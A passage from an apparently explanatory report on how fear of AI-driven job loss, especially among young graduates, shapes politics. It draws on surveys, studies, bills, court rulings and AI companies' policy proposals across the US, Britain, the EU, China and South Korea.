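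Leicht also worries that jobs will turn AI into a partisan issue. In *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?* (2025), he expects Democrats to run against AI because their voters are the most exposed to it. Republicans are allied with technology companies and could instead celebrate the construction jobs that data centres bring. He concludes that it is a mistake to count on fear of job losses to produce strong AI regulation.

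The parties have not yet divided so clearly. While running for governor of Michigan, the Republican Tom Leonard called for a one-year moratorium on data centres and said AI would make it harder to find work, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, opposes a moratorium even though he has forecast 25% unemployment among recent graduates.

If Leicht is right, a jobs scare would bring limits on data centres and protection for established professions, while entry-level hiring stayed low. Votes on AI, including those on severe-risk rules that both parties once supported, would increasingly follow party lines.

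### Buying AI to control unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied how local governments in China responded to unrest. They used news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (such as threats to boycott) between 2014 and 2020. They then searched about 3 million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by the police and other security agencies.

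When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, or roughly 18 events, its security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs.

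Another factor, such as a fast-changing local economy, could cause both unrest and police purchases of facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether local people also protest, but police are unlikely to buy facial recognition because of the storm itself. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations.

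The estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24, so the lower figures are safer to rely on. Bad weather can also reduce incomes and tax receipts, but controlling for both hardly changed the result.

It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually favours unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller, so weather that would have brought 10 extra events of unrest brought between 7 and 8. AI and cameras together cut the effect by at least half, while cameras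 alone made no clear difference.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference to protests, which counts against the idea that well-run places just have both more technology and less unrest. However, the estimate for AI alone is not very precise. The protest counts also come from news reports, so if police got better at keeping protests out of the news, it would look as if they had prevented them.

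The firms that sold the technology also gained. In the two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%, some of them for shops and other commercial customers. Before the contract, these firms had not produced more software than others. They also gained more than firms that won contracts from other public bodies in the same places, so the security work itself seems to have mattered. Their chance of starting to export tripled, but exporting was rare, with only 176 export deals found among 7,837 firms. One explanation for the gains is that firms could reuse what they learned from government data. Unrest can therefore lead to enablement, as the government pays for better AI and the AI helps it stay in power.

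The study counts unrest of every kind, so it does not show how a government would respond to jobless graduates in particular. Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI. Chinese officials can also combine control with concessions, as they did in 2022 when they arrested protesters and then dropped most pandemic controls.

The result may not apply to democracies, mainly because voters, courts and privacy laws limit what the police can buy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. But police in democracies also want to identify rioters, and after riots in England in August 2024, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues mention DARPA, the American military research agency behind the early internet, as a case in which a democracy's security spending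 also produced commercial technology. They still think the effect matters more in autocracies, which otherwise tend to discourage innovation.

A democracy could also restrict AI at work while expanding it in policing, since different ministries handle them. In a more extreme case, people whose labour is no longer needed would have less power to influence a government. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the small chance that AI as capable as people concentrates the economy so much that democratic institutions break.

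Researchers could test the control view in democracies by comparing police purchases in cities that recently had unrest with purchases in similar cities that did not. They could also check whether new AI laws give the police broader exemptions after protests. A rise in purchases after unrest over jobs, with no new help for people starting their careers, would be strong evidence for the control view.

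### What rival states do to a slowdown

Competition between countries discourages a government from restricting AI, whatever its voters want. Warner argues that a moratorium on data centres "simply means China is going to move quicker", according to the website Progressives for AI. Leicht argues against an American pause on developing the most advanced models because the United States leads China in this field largely through better chips, and China could use the pause to build up its own chip industry. A fair treaty would have to limit that growth too, and he thinks checking whether China complied would be extremely difficult.

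The cost of rules that protect jobs, however, depends on whether someone abroad can do the work. Suppose AI cuts the cost of writing software by 30%, and one country forbids firms to replace trainees with AI. Its firms charge $100 for work that foreign rivals sell for $70. The firms lose customers, and eventually the trainees lose their jobs anyway. A hospital that has to employ trainee doctors faces much less foreign competition, because few patients will travel abroad for routine care. Limits on automated cranes are also easier to keep, since cargo for New York has to land nearby.

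Programming and customer service are easy to move abroad, so foreign competition makes restrictions on AI especially costly in the jobs where young office workers might want them. A hiring subsidy avoids much of this problem because it leaves firms free to use AI, but the government has to pay for it.

Politicians sometimes accept a loss of competitiveness to protect jobs. In December 2024, Donald Trump's populist supporters and his allies in the technology industry fought over visas for skilled foreign workers. The populists were willing to give up some growth to keep jobs for Americans, though Leicht judges that the technology side came out slightly ahead. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first statewide moratorium on permits for large new data centres. It will last up to a year while regulators write stricter standards on energy costs and the environment.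 The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, warns that the backlash against data centres could hurt American leadership in AI.

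## What people who fear for their jobs want done about AI

A government weighing jobs against competitiveness needs to know what worried voters want. Surveys can show whether losing work to AI has become a shared grievance, and whether those who feel it want new rules on AI or something else.

### How common the fear is

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and this view has spread fastest among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Among those aged 18 to 29, 73% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. People aged 30 to 64, who were more worried than young adults in 2024, were now about as likely to expect losses. Only people over 65 were less likely to, at 63%.

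The *Harvard Youth Poll* (Harvard Institute of Politics, 2025) surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 and found that 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects in November 2025. While 44% expected AI to take away more opportunities for them than it would create, 14% expected it to create more. College graduates were more pessimistic than people without a degree, as one would expect if AI mainly threatens office work. Majorities of both young Democrats (66%) and young Republicans (59%) saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, so the issue had not yet become as partisan as Leicht fears.

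Current payroll records cannot refute a forecast for the next 20 years, but some young people believe they have already lost a job to AI. In a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, reported in *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026), 3% said their employer had replaced them with AI, and another 24% said they knew someone this had happened to.

The 3% is probably too high. About 76 million Americans are in that age group, so 3% would be roughly 2.3 million people. In October 2026, only 3.17 million unemployed Americans of all ages had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Some of the 2.3 million would have found other work since, but dismissals on that scale should still appear in the payroll records, and those records show that young workers' departures from exposed occupations have slowed. The 3% also comes from only about 32 respondents, so a few careless answers would noticeably change it.

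The 24% could arise even if only 0.27% of people had lost a job to AI, assuming everyone knows 100 people well enough to hear why they lost a job. The chance of knowing at least one person who lost a job to AI would then be 1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰, or about 24%. The share of people who know someone who lost a job to AI can therefore grow much faster than the share who lost one. Neither figure covers people whom firms never hired. Cyrus Beschloss, whose firm ran the poll, told Talev that it is "easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause".

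Only 10% of the British public named AI as the main reason for the fall in entry-level vacancies, compared with 19% of university students, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). The most common answer, at 31%, was a combination of causes. Employers gave AI a larger role. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 22% of the 460 employers using AI said they had cut jobs or reduced hiring because of it, ranging from 9% of firms with 11 to 49 staff to 29% of those with 250 to 999. These figures do not measure how many jobs each firm cut, and managers may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales because it reflects better on them.

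### A worry about other people's jobs

People worry more about AI's effect on the economy than on their own jobs. King's College London found that 69% of workers in Britain were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, while 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job. Among graduates, 45% were worried about their own job. This supports Hall's argument that the political effect could reach well beyond the people who lose work.

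The fear also ranks low among young Americans' concerns. Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) asked 2,018 people aged 18 to 29 in the spring which national issue concerned them most. Only 1% said jobs or unemployment, while 10% said the economy and 7% inflation. Too few said AI for the results to list it separately.

In the autumn edition of the same poll, the cost of living ranked first among threats to long-term financial security, at 79%, followed by the power of large corporations and trade wars, both at 68%, according to *Young Americans are losing faith in the future* (Peck and Talev, 2026). Majorities supported a wealth tax, government health insurance for everyone, and a ban on share trading by members of Congress, all of which a politician could offer young voters without regulating AI.

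The autumn poll also bears on Gurr's idea of relative deprivation, because young people's expectations have fallen, which leaves less room for disappointment. For the first time, slightly more young people expected to end up worse off than their parents (27%) than better off (25%), though the difference is within the margin of error. In 2003, 74% of college students expected to do better than their parents, compared with 28% now.

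Boles (2026), in *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans*, asked the poll's organisers whether they were surprised that young Americans had not organised as young Europeans had. Betsy Fischer Martin, the institute's director, replied, "This hasn't hit them all of a sudden." If she is right, most young Americans have not had the sharp reversal that Davies's J-curve requires.

### Safety before innovation

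In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used an experiment to study which AI rules people prefer. The participants were 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three pairs each about AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people from harm by AI or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. A computer assigned these features at random, so any difference in how often people chose proposals with a given feature reflects the feature itself.

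When choosing between two proposals, people chose those aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. These figures understate the preference for safety, because in roughly 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. Where the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about three times in five. They also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong. For AI at work, people had no clear preference between government and company rules.

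A vote for "safety" at work is hard to interpret because it could mean protection from dismissal, surveillance or injury. None of the proposals included a tax, a hiring subsidy or a limit on replacing staff. The experiment shows that people will accept slower innovation in return for protection, but it does not show that they want rules about jobs.

People who saw AI as risky, or expected it to affect them personally, chose safety more often. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomised the rules, not people's views of AI. Support for regulating AI did not differ by occupation, which Lundgren and Tallberg take to mean that concern about jobs is widely shared. Another possible explanation is that the occupational categories were too broad to show differences, such as between a junior programmer and a surgeon.

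Battiston and colleagues randomly chose who received a warning about jobs, but two months later the warning no longer affected which policies people wanted. A poll taken soon after alarming news may therefore overstate how much people will want new rules when a legislature votes.

### Expecting to be replaced without being afraid

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He classified workers by what they value most in a job: the work itself (33%), pay and benefits (26%), the company of other people (23%) or status (17%).

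Workers who thought AI would replace them were no more likely than other workers to favour right-wing or populist parties in any of the four groups. Jacobs also asked roughly 1,500 British workers whether the political and economic system is "rigged", and those who expected AI to take their job were no more likely to say yes. They favoured redistribution more than others only if they valued work mainly for the company of others or, less clearly, for status. Even then, their support rose by only about an eighth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of perceived threat.

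Many people who expect AI to replace them are not afraid of it. Among workers who expect to be replaced, 54% of those motivated by status thought AI would make more work available in their industry, compared with 44% of those who value the work itself and 23% of those motivated by pay. A programmer, for example, may expect AI to take over her job and also expect to move to a better one.

Whether people expect AI to harm jobs across their industry is a better measure of fear, and it gives a different result. British workers who expected such harm were more likely to call the system rigged, especially if they valued status or the work itself. Those who expected harm and valued the work itself or the pay also wanted more redistribution. The difference in measures might explain why Knotz, whose question also covered "job opportunities", found a link between fear and populist support among graduates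 and Jacobs did not. The two studies also classify parties and workers differently.

Jacobs stresses that these are correlations. People who already think the system is rigged may expect AI to be one more thing that benefits the rich. His comparisons also leave out the 1,128 adults in the sample who were not working, so they are weak evidence about graduates who have never had an office job.

Jacobs also asked workers what guaranteed income, as a percentage of their salary, would persuade them to leave their job. About three-quarters would leave for their full salary or less, while a fifth would refuse even 120% of it. The refusal rate was 23% among people who value the work itself and 14% among those who work mainly for pay. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers, but would not replace everything they lose.

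Among people who accepted one of the offers, those aged 18 to 29 wanted 73% of their salary on average, and those over 55 wanted 78%. A basic income might therefore appeal more to the young, though the offers were about choosing to leave a job, which is quite different from never getting one.

### Whom people blame

People who fear losing work to AI demand AI rules only if they blame AI or the firms that make and use it. Older research suggests they often blame something else. In *Misattributed Blame?*, the political scientist Nicole Wu used a survey from the 2016 American election and found that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want less immigration. This held even after she controlled for the usual explanations of such views. The finding is a correlation, however, and people in those jobs may have disliked trade for other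 reasons.

In an experiment, the economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik had Americans read invented news about layoffs and varied the cause between new technology, weak demand, bad management and moving the work abroad. Those who read that technology caused the layoffs became more likely to want protection from imports, although this would not address the technology. Support for protection rose more among those who read that the work had moved abroad. Only the stories about bad management increased support for giving the workers more financial help. If voters react to AI in the same way, a government could respond with tariffs.

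Learning more about automation may not change which policies workers support. Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* reports three experiments in which American workers read about the effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatens American jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

All three studies predate ChatGPT, and people may find AI easier to blame than earlier machines. The Harvard Institute of Politics asked young Americans separately about several possible threats to their job prospects, and 59% saw AI as a threat, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that attitudes to AI and to globalisation have common roots. If so, hostility to AI may add to hostility to trade instead of replacing it.

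People who blame AI for lost jobs don't necessarily expect AI companies to fix the problem. King's College London asked the British public who should be mainly responsible for preparing young people for a job market shaped by AI. Respondents could choose up to two answers. Schools came first (35%), followed by the government (34%) and universities (26%), while only 13% chose AI companies. Britons who lose out may turn to the state, as graduates did in Egypt, and ask for training places before they ask for laws on AI.

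### Job losses and trust in democracy

Using a large European survey, Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs found that people who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with how democracy works. They then ran experiments in Britain and the United States in which some people read about a future where AI replaces workers and others read about one where it creates jobs. Those who read about replacement trusted democracy less and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI.

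The fall in willingness to take part in politics supports the view that job losses make people withdraw from it, and it fits Battiston and colleagues' result on petitions. However, reading a short text about an imagined future is a weak substitute for a year of rejected job applications, and the text's effect may fade.

Outside experiments, party loyalty seems to affect young Americans' confidence in democracy much more than money does. In the Harvard Institute of Politics poll, 70% of those struggling financially or just getting by said American democracy was in trouble or had failed, compared with 61% of those doing well. The figure was 80% for Democrats and 41% for Republicans.

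### Do the young want different rules?

Young people in Britain are as worried about AI job losses as the general public but less keen to restrict AI. King's College London polled 2,000 people aged 16 and over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29 and 1,000 university students in April 2026. In each group, 68–69% were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses. The survey then offered pairs of opposing statements, most of which included a drawback. The table gives the share of each group that chose the statement shown. The figures in brackets exclude "don't know" answers.

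| Statement | All adults | Ages 16–29 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI companies closely, even if that slows development | 66% (84%) | 57% (72%) | 63% (70%) |
| Protect jobs and working conditions, even if growth is weaker | 53% (71%) | 49% (63%) | 50% (56%) |
| Tax companies that replace workers with AI to fund retraining, even if adoption slows | 53% (72%) | 53% (65%) | 55% (63%) |
| Government should guarantee retraining and support for displaced workers | 53% (66%) | 51% (64%) | 56% (63%) |

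Older people answered "don't know" more often than students, so leaving out those answers affects the comparison. Among people with a view, the young were 12 points less likely than the whole public to want close regulation, and students were 15 points less likely to put jobs before growth. The groups hardly differed on retraining, a form of compensation. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly found that support for regulating AI rises with age across the seven countries they studied.

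Young people may be less keen on restricting AI because they use it more and expect their careers to depend on it. In the British survey, 43% of students thought AI was good for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. The strongest support for restricting AI therefore comes from older people, who have so far kept their jobs and are more likely to vote. A restriction designed to please them could protect existing staff and do little for people trying to get hired.

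The tax on companies that replace workers has a similar weakness, because a firm that stopped recruiting trainees without dismissing anyone might pay nothing unless the law compared its hiring with that of earlier years. Even so, 49% of the 506 employers in the survey supported the tax and 43% opposed it.

Young people also seem more likely to expect AI to cause unrest. Asked what AI would do to jobs, 22% of the British public said it would eliminate them so fast that it would cause civil unrest, compared with 28% of people aged 16 to 29 and 34% of students. Most of that difference again arises because young people and students were less likely to answer "don't know". Among those with a view, the shares were 32%, 35% and 37%. Employers were the least likely to expect unrest, at 10%.

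## What parties and governments have done so far

Most politicians who talk about AI and work want their country to use more AI. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Britain, Germany, Brazil and Japan, but not China or South Korea.

Few of the speeches concerned AI, so the researchers first used word lists in many languages to find 19,411 that might be relevant. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to identify, in the original languages, 5,317 that linked AI to work. The model labelled each of these with up to two diagnoses (AI as a threat or as an opportunity) and up to two responses. The model and a human coder agreed on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of 538 cases, and in 85.8% of another 190 that included many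 difficult ones. Chueri and Törnberg withheld the speaker's party from the model, though a speech often reveals it.

Politicians are linking AI to work more often, in about one speech in 175 in early 2026 compared with one in 520 in 2023. The table lists the responses they proposed, with training separate from compensation.

| Response | Share of all responses | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|
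| Enablement | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39%) |
| Restriction | 21.8% | Copyright and protection of creative work (36%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees (46%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64%) |

Safeguards against job displacement made up 27% of the restriction category, or about 6% of all responses. The split into topics is rougher than the four main categories, but it suggests that even politicians who want to restrict AI are often thinking about something other than jobs.

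Parties differ mainly in what they think AI will do to work. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called AI a threat, and the radical left mainly proposed restriction. Greens leaned towards seeing a threat but proposed restriction and enablement about equally. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities at similar rates and mostly favoured enablement. Among liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right, 80–86% of speeches that took a clear view presented AI as an opportunity.

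The radical right's position is surprising because studies have linked exposure to automation with votes for those parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that talk of national strength and the danger of falling behind suits the radical right better than workplace rules do. Workers who vote for a radical-right party because they fear automation may therefore help elect politicians who want to speed it up.

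Parties in government also spoke more favourably about AI than parties in opposition, after accounting for party family, country and year. This doesn't show that taking office makes a party more favourable to AI. Speeches are an imperfect guide to laws, and few people had lost work to AI when politicians gave these speeches, which may explain why the speeches so seldom mentioned compensation.

### Bills in Congress

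Members of the US Congress have introduced bills on AI and jobs, but Congress has passed none of them. Any still pending when the new Congress meets in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act has support from both parties. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in November 2025, and three House members, including a Republican, introduced their own version in June 2026, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). It would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department, which would publish the totals. The Senate bill would also require them to report jobs they leave unfilled because of AI. Those reports would be unusually useful for measuring a hiring freeze, but they would miss junior jobs that firms never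 created. Both senators have warned of very high unemployment, but their bill only requires reporting.

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop the building of AI data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would forbid both new centres and upgrades to existing ones until Congress had passed laws that did all of the following:

- required the federal government to approve AI products before release, to protect workers, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity";
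- put policies in place to prevent job displacement by AI, and shared the wealth from AI with the public;
- protected electricity customers and the environment, let communities reject a data centre, ended subsidies, and required union jobs at the centres.

The bill therefore makes both job protection and protection against catastrophe conditions, so neither could be traded away for the other. To address the fear that other countries would race ahead, it would also bar American companies from exporting chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country both requires prior approval of AI products and has policies to prevent job losses, so this would be close to a total ban on such exports.

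Nine House Democrats co-sponsored Ocasio-Cortez's version of the AI data center moratorium bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Two weeks after the midterms, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The demand has moved towards the party's mainstream, though it is unclear whether these Democrats would insist on all of Sanders's conditions.

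Other Democrats prefer compensation and training. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers and jobseekers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. Supporters say it would finance training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. The paid work could give beginners the experience that employers no longer provide. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The extension would not help graduates who have never worked long enough to qualify for benefits.

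### Layoff notices and workplace rules in the states

New York, California and Connecticut have added AI to the notices that firms must give before a mass layoff. New York did so first, in 2025, and no employer cited AI in a notice there in the following year, according to Giella. Yet employers across the country blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so a proportional share of those cuts would be about 8,500. Some layoffs would have been too small to require a notice. Executives may also be more willing to tell investors that AI is saving on staff than to tell a labour department in writing.

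California's version, SB 951, applies from July 2027 to layoffs that AI wholly or substantially causes. It also orders the state to study AI's effect on hiring. That study may matter more for graduates than the layoff notices, because a firm that only stops recruiting has no one to notify.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 and three other workplace laws on 30 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). SB 947 prevents employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss someone. The other two limit workplace surveillance, including software that infers workers' emotions. Unions sponsored SB 947 and SB 951, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

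These laws regulate how firms treat their staff, but not how many people they employ. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes two other new Californian laws that go further. One prevents the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and the other requires employees and contractors in public schools to be human. Both apply to public bodies, which face little foreign competition and cannot move abroad. No state has passed similar protections for junior programmers.

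New York's legislature has also passed an AI Labor Information Act, which would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. In late August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

### AI in the midterm campaigns

In the November 2026 midterms, candidates from both parties campaigned on AI-related job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda. By its count, Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, with some races still undecided.

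Polls gave different pictures of how much AI mattered to voters, depending on the question. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important issue in an open-ended New York Times/Siena poll before the election. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote in an NBC exit poll. A voter can call several issues major but can name only one as the most important. The Times/Siena question is better for judging whether AI decided votes, and the NBC question for judging whether voters would welcome action.

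Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

Of the $72.3 million in political spending on AI, groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million and groups close to the industry spent $27.9 million. Two of the pro-regulation groups campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Many of them might have lost anyway because the election was a Democratic landslide, but members of Congress may still be more wary of opposing such groups.

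Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but he thinks strong legislation on the most advanced models has become much more likely. He expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that is tougher than the House's pending FRONTIER Act and requires the government to test and approve the most powerful models. If he is right, voters who were mainly angry about other things will have changed AI policy, and the link between fear of losing work and new AI rules will be very indirect.

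President Trump remains the largest obstacle to AI regulation. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Earlier that month he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. In late September he hosted AI executives who, he said, had made a "morally binding" agreement on safety (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*), but such an agreement has no legal force.

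If every Democrat voted together, a bill would need five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House. Rules on AI and jobs would therefore need Republican votes, which a measure like the Warner–Hawley bill might attract.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has responded to youth unemployment by paying for jobs, without treating AI as the main cause. In its November 2025 budget, the government funded six-month paid placements for people aged 18 to 21 who had claimed Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, and looked for work for 18 months. Graduates in low-skilled jobs, such as café work, would not qualify. The government planned about 55,000 placements, enough for about one in 18 of the nearly one million Britons aged 16 to 24 who were not in education, employment or training at the time.

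Britain's government has also passed a law, unrelated to AI, that may discourage hiring. From January 2027, employees will gain protection from unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years, which makes hiring someone without experience riskier. Labour promised in 2024 to place binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

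The European Union's Youth Guarantee is older and broader. Since 2020, member states have committed to offering everyone under 30 a job, further education, an apprenticeship or a traineeship within four months of leaving education or losing work. The guarantee is a recommendation, so nobody can sue for a place. A government can also meet it by offering another course instead of a job.

Under the EU's AI Act, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. The Act's rules on software that sorts job applicants or evaluates staff were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. These rules are meant to make such software fair and keep humans in charge of it. A separate law requires a human to make any decision to dismiss someone who works through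 a digital platform, such as a delivery rider. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### China and South Korea

Chinese courts have done more than most legislatures to stop firms dismissing people because of AI. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes it impossible to carry out, as when a factory has to relocate. Firms have argued that AI is such a change.

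In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which a company had automated its map data collection and dismissed a man who did the work by hand. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's business decision, so it could not pass the risk on to its employee. A Hangzhou court reached a similar conclusion in a case publicised in 2026. A technology firm had told a man who checked the output of AI models that AI could do his job, and offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. When he refused, the firm dismissed him. The court found the dismissal unlawful and the offer unreasonable.

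Chinese courts do not have to follow each other's decisions, but authorities publicise cases like these to guide employers and judges. The rulings protect people who already have jobs, but they also give firms a reason not to hire beginners whose work AI may soon do, because those beginners would be hard to dismiss later.

The Chinese government also subsidises graduate hiring. In 2025 it offered employers up to 1,500 yuan, roughly a week's starting pay for a graduate, for each new graduate or unemployed young person they hired. That is too little to persuade a firm to hire someone if it could save a whole salary by using AI. In the same year the government's "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027. China is promoting AI while protecting existing staff, which may be the least helpful combination for someone looking for a first job.

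South Korea has reason to worry about workers starting their careers in particular. The Bank of Korea reported in October 2025 that people aged 15 to 29 held 211,000 fewer jobs than three years earlier, and that 208,000 of those losses were in industries highly exposed to AI. The number of young Koreans is shrinking, which would reduce youth employment anyway, but it would not concentrate the losses in exposed industries.

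South Korea's main measure is similar to the subsidy for junior hires that Leicht prefers. The government pays smaller firms up to 7.2 million won (about $5,000) for hiring and retaining a young person, a little over a quarter of a year's pay at the minimum wage. The programme was not designed around AI, and it mostly excludes the large firms whose jobs graduates want most. President Lee Jae-myung instead asked those firms to recruit more young people in September 2025, and Samsung then promised to hire 60,000 people over five years. The effect of that promise is hard to measure, since Samsung would have hired many of them anyway.

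South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of very large models and other duties on providers of AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring. The government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year.

### What AI companies propose

Compensation is the rarest response in parliaments, but AI companies often propose it. In May 2025, Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which the government would collect perhaps 3% of an AI company's revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. At that pace, a 3% tax would raise about $1 billion a year from Anthropic, or less than $4 for each American adult. Divided among only a million graduates who had missed out on office work, it would come to about $1,000 each.

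The company's revenue had grown more than 14-fold in a year. If it grew that much again, the tax would raise about $50 per adult. The tax could soon help a small group, but it could not support everyone unless AI companies became a very large part of the economy.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas sorted by how severe the disruption might be. It suggested that grants for training workers would make sense in any case, while a token tax or a national wealth fund might suit more severe disruption. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's gains, trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and benefits that expand automatically when measures of displacement pass a threshold. It also called for safeguards against dangerous AI systems.

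Most of these proposals would let firms go on replacing beginners. AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer them, since compensating displaced workers costs them less than a rule against using their products. Taxes on AI use are the exception, because a company that proposes one risks some of its own revenue. According to Gage, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants a single federal law on AI to override state laws, which include some of the job protections described above.

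### Have job rules and severe-risk rules advanced together?

The table sorts the main measures by purpose. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has yet measured the effects of most of them.

| Measure | Aimed at | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect on entry-level hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill on reporting AI job losses | Jobs | Not passed | None directly |
| US trust fund for workers | Jobs | Not passed | Small rise, if it pays for work placements |
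| US bill extending unemployment benefits | Jobs | Not passed | None |
| US data centre moratorium | Both | Not passed | Little, unless computing becomes scarce |
| US FRONTIER Act | Severe risks | Not passed | None |
| California's 2025 law on advanced models | Severe risks | Enacted | None |
| California's limits on dismissal by software | Jobs | Enacted | Little |
| AI in layoff notices (New York, Connecticut, California) | Jobs | Enacted | None |
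| California's protection of university faculty | Jobs | Enacted | Keeps some academic posts open |
| EU AI Act | Both | Enacted, in stages | Little |
| British jobs placements | Jobs | Funded | Rise among the long-term unemployed |
| Chinese rulings on AI dismissals | Jobs | Decided | Possible fall |
| Chinese graduate hiring subsidy | Jobs | Offered in 2025 | Very small rise |
| South Korean youth hiring subsidy | Jobs | In force | Small rise |
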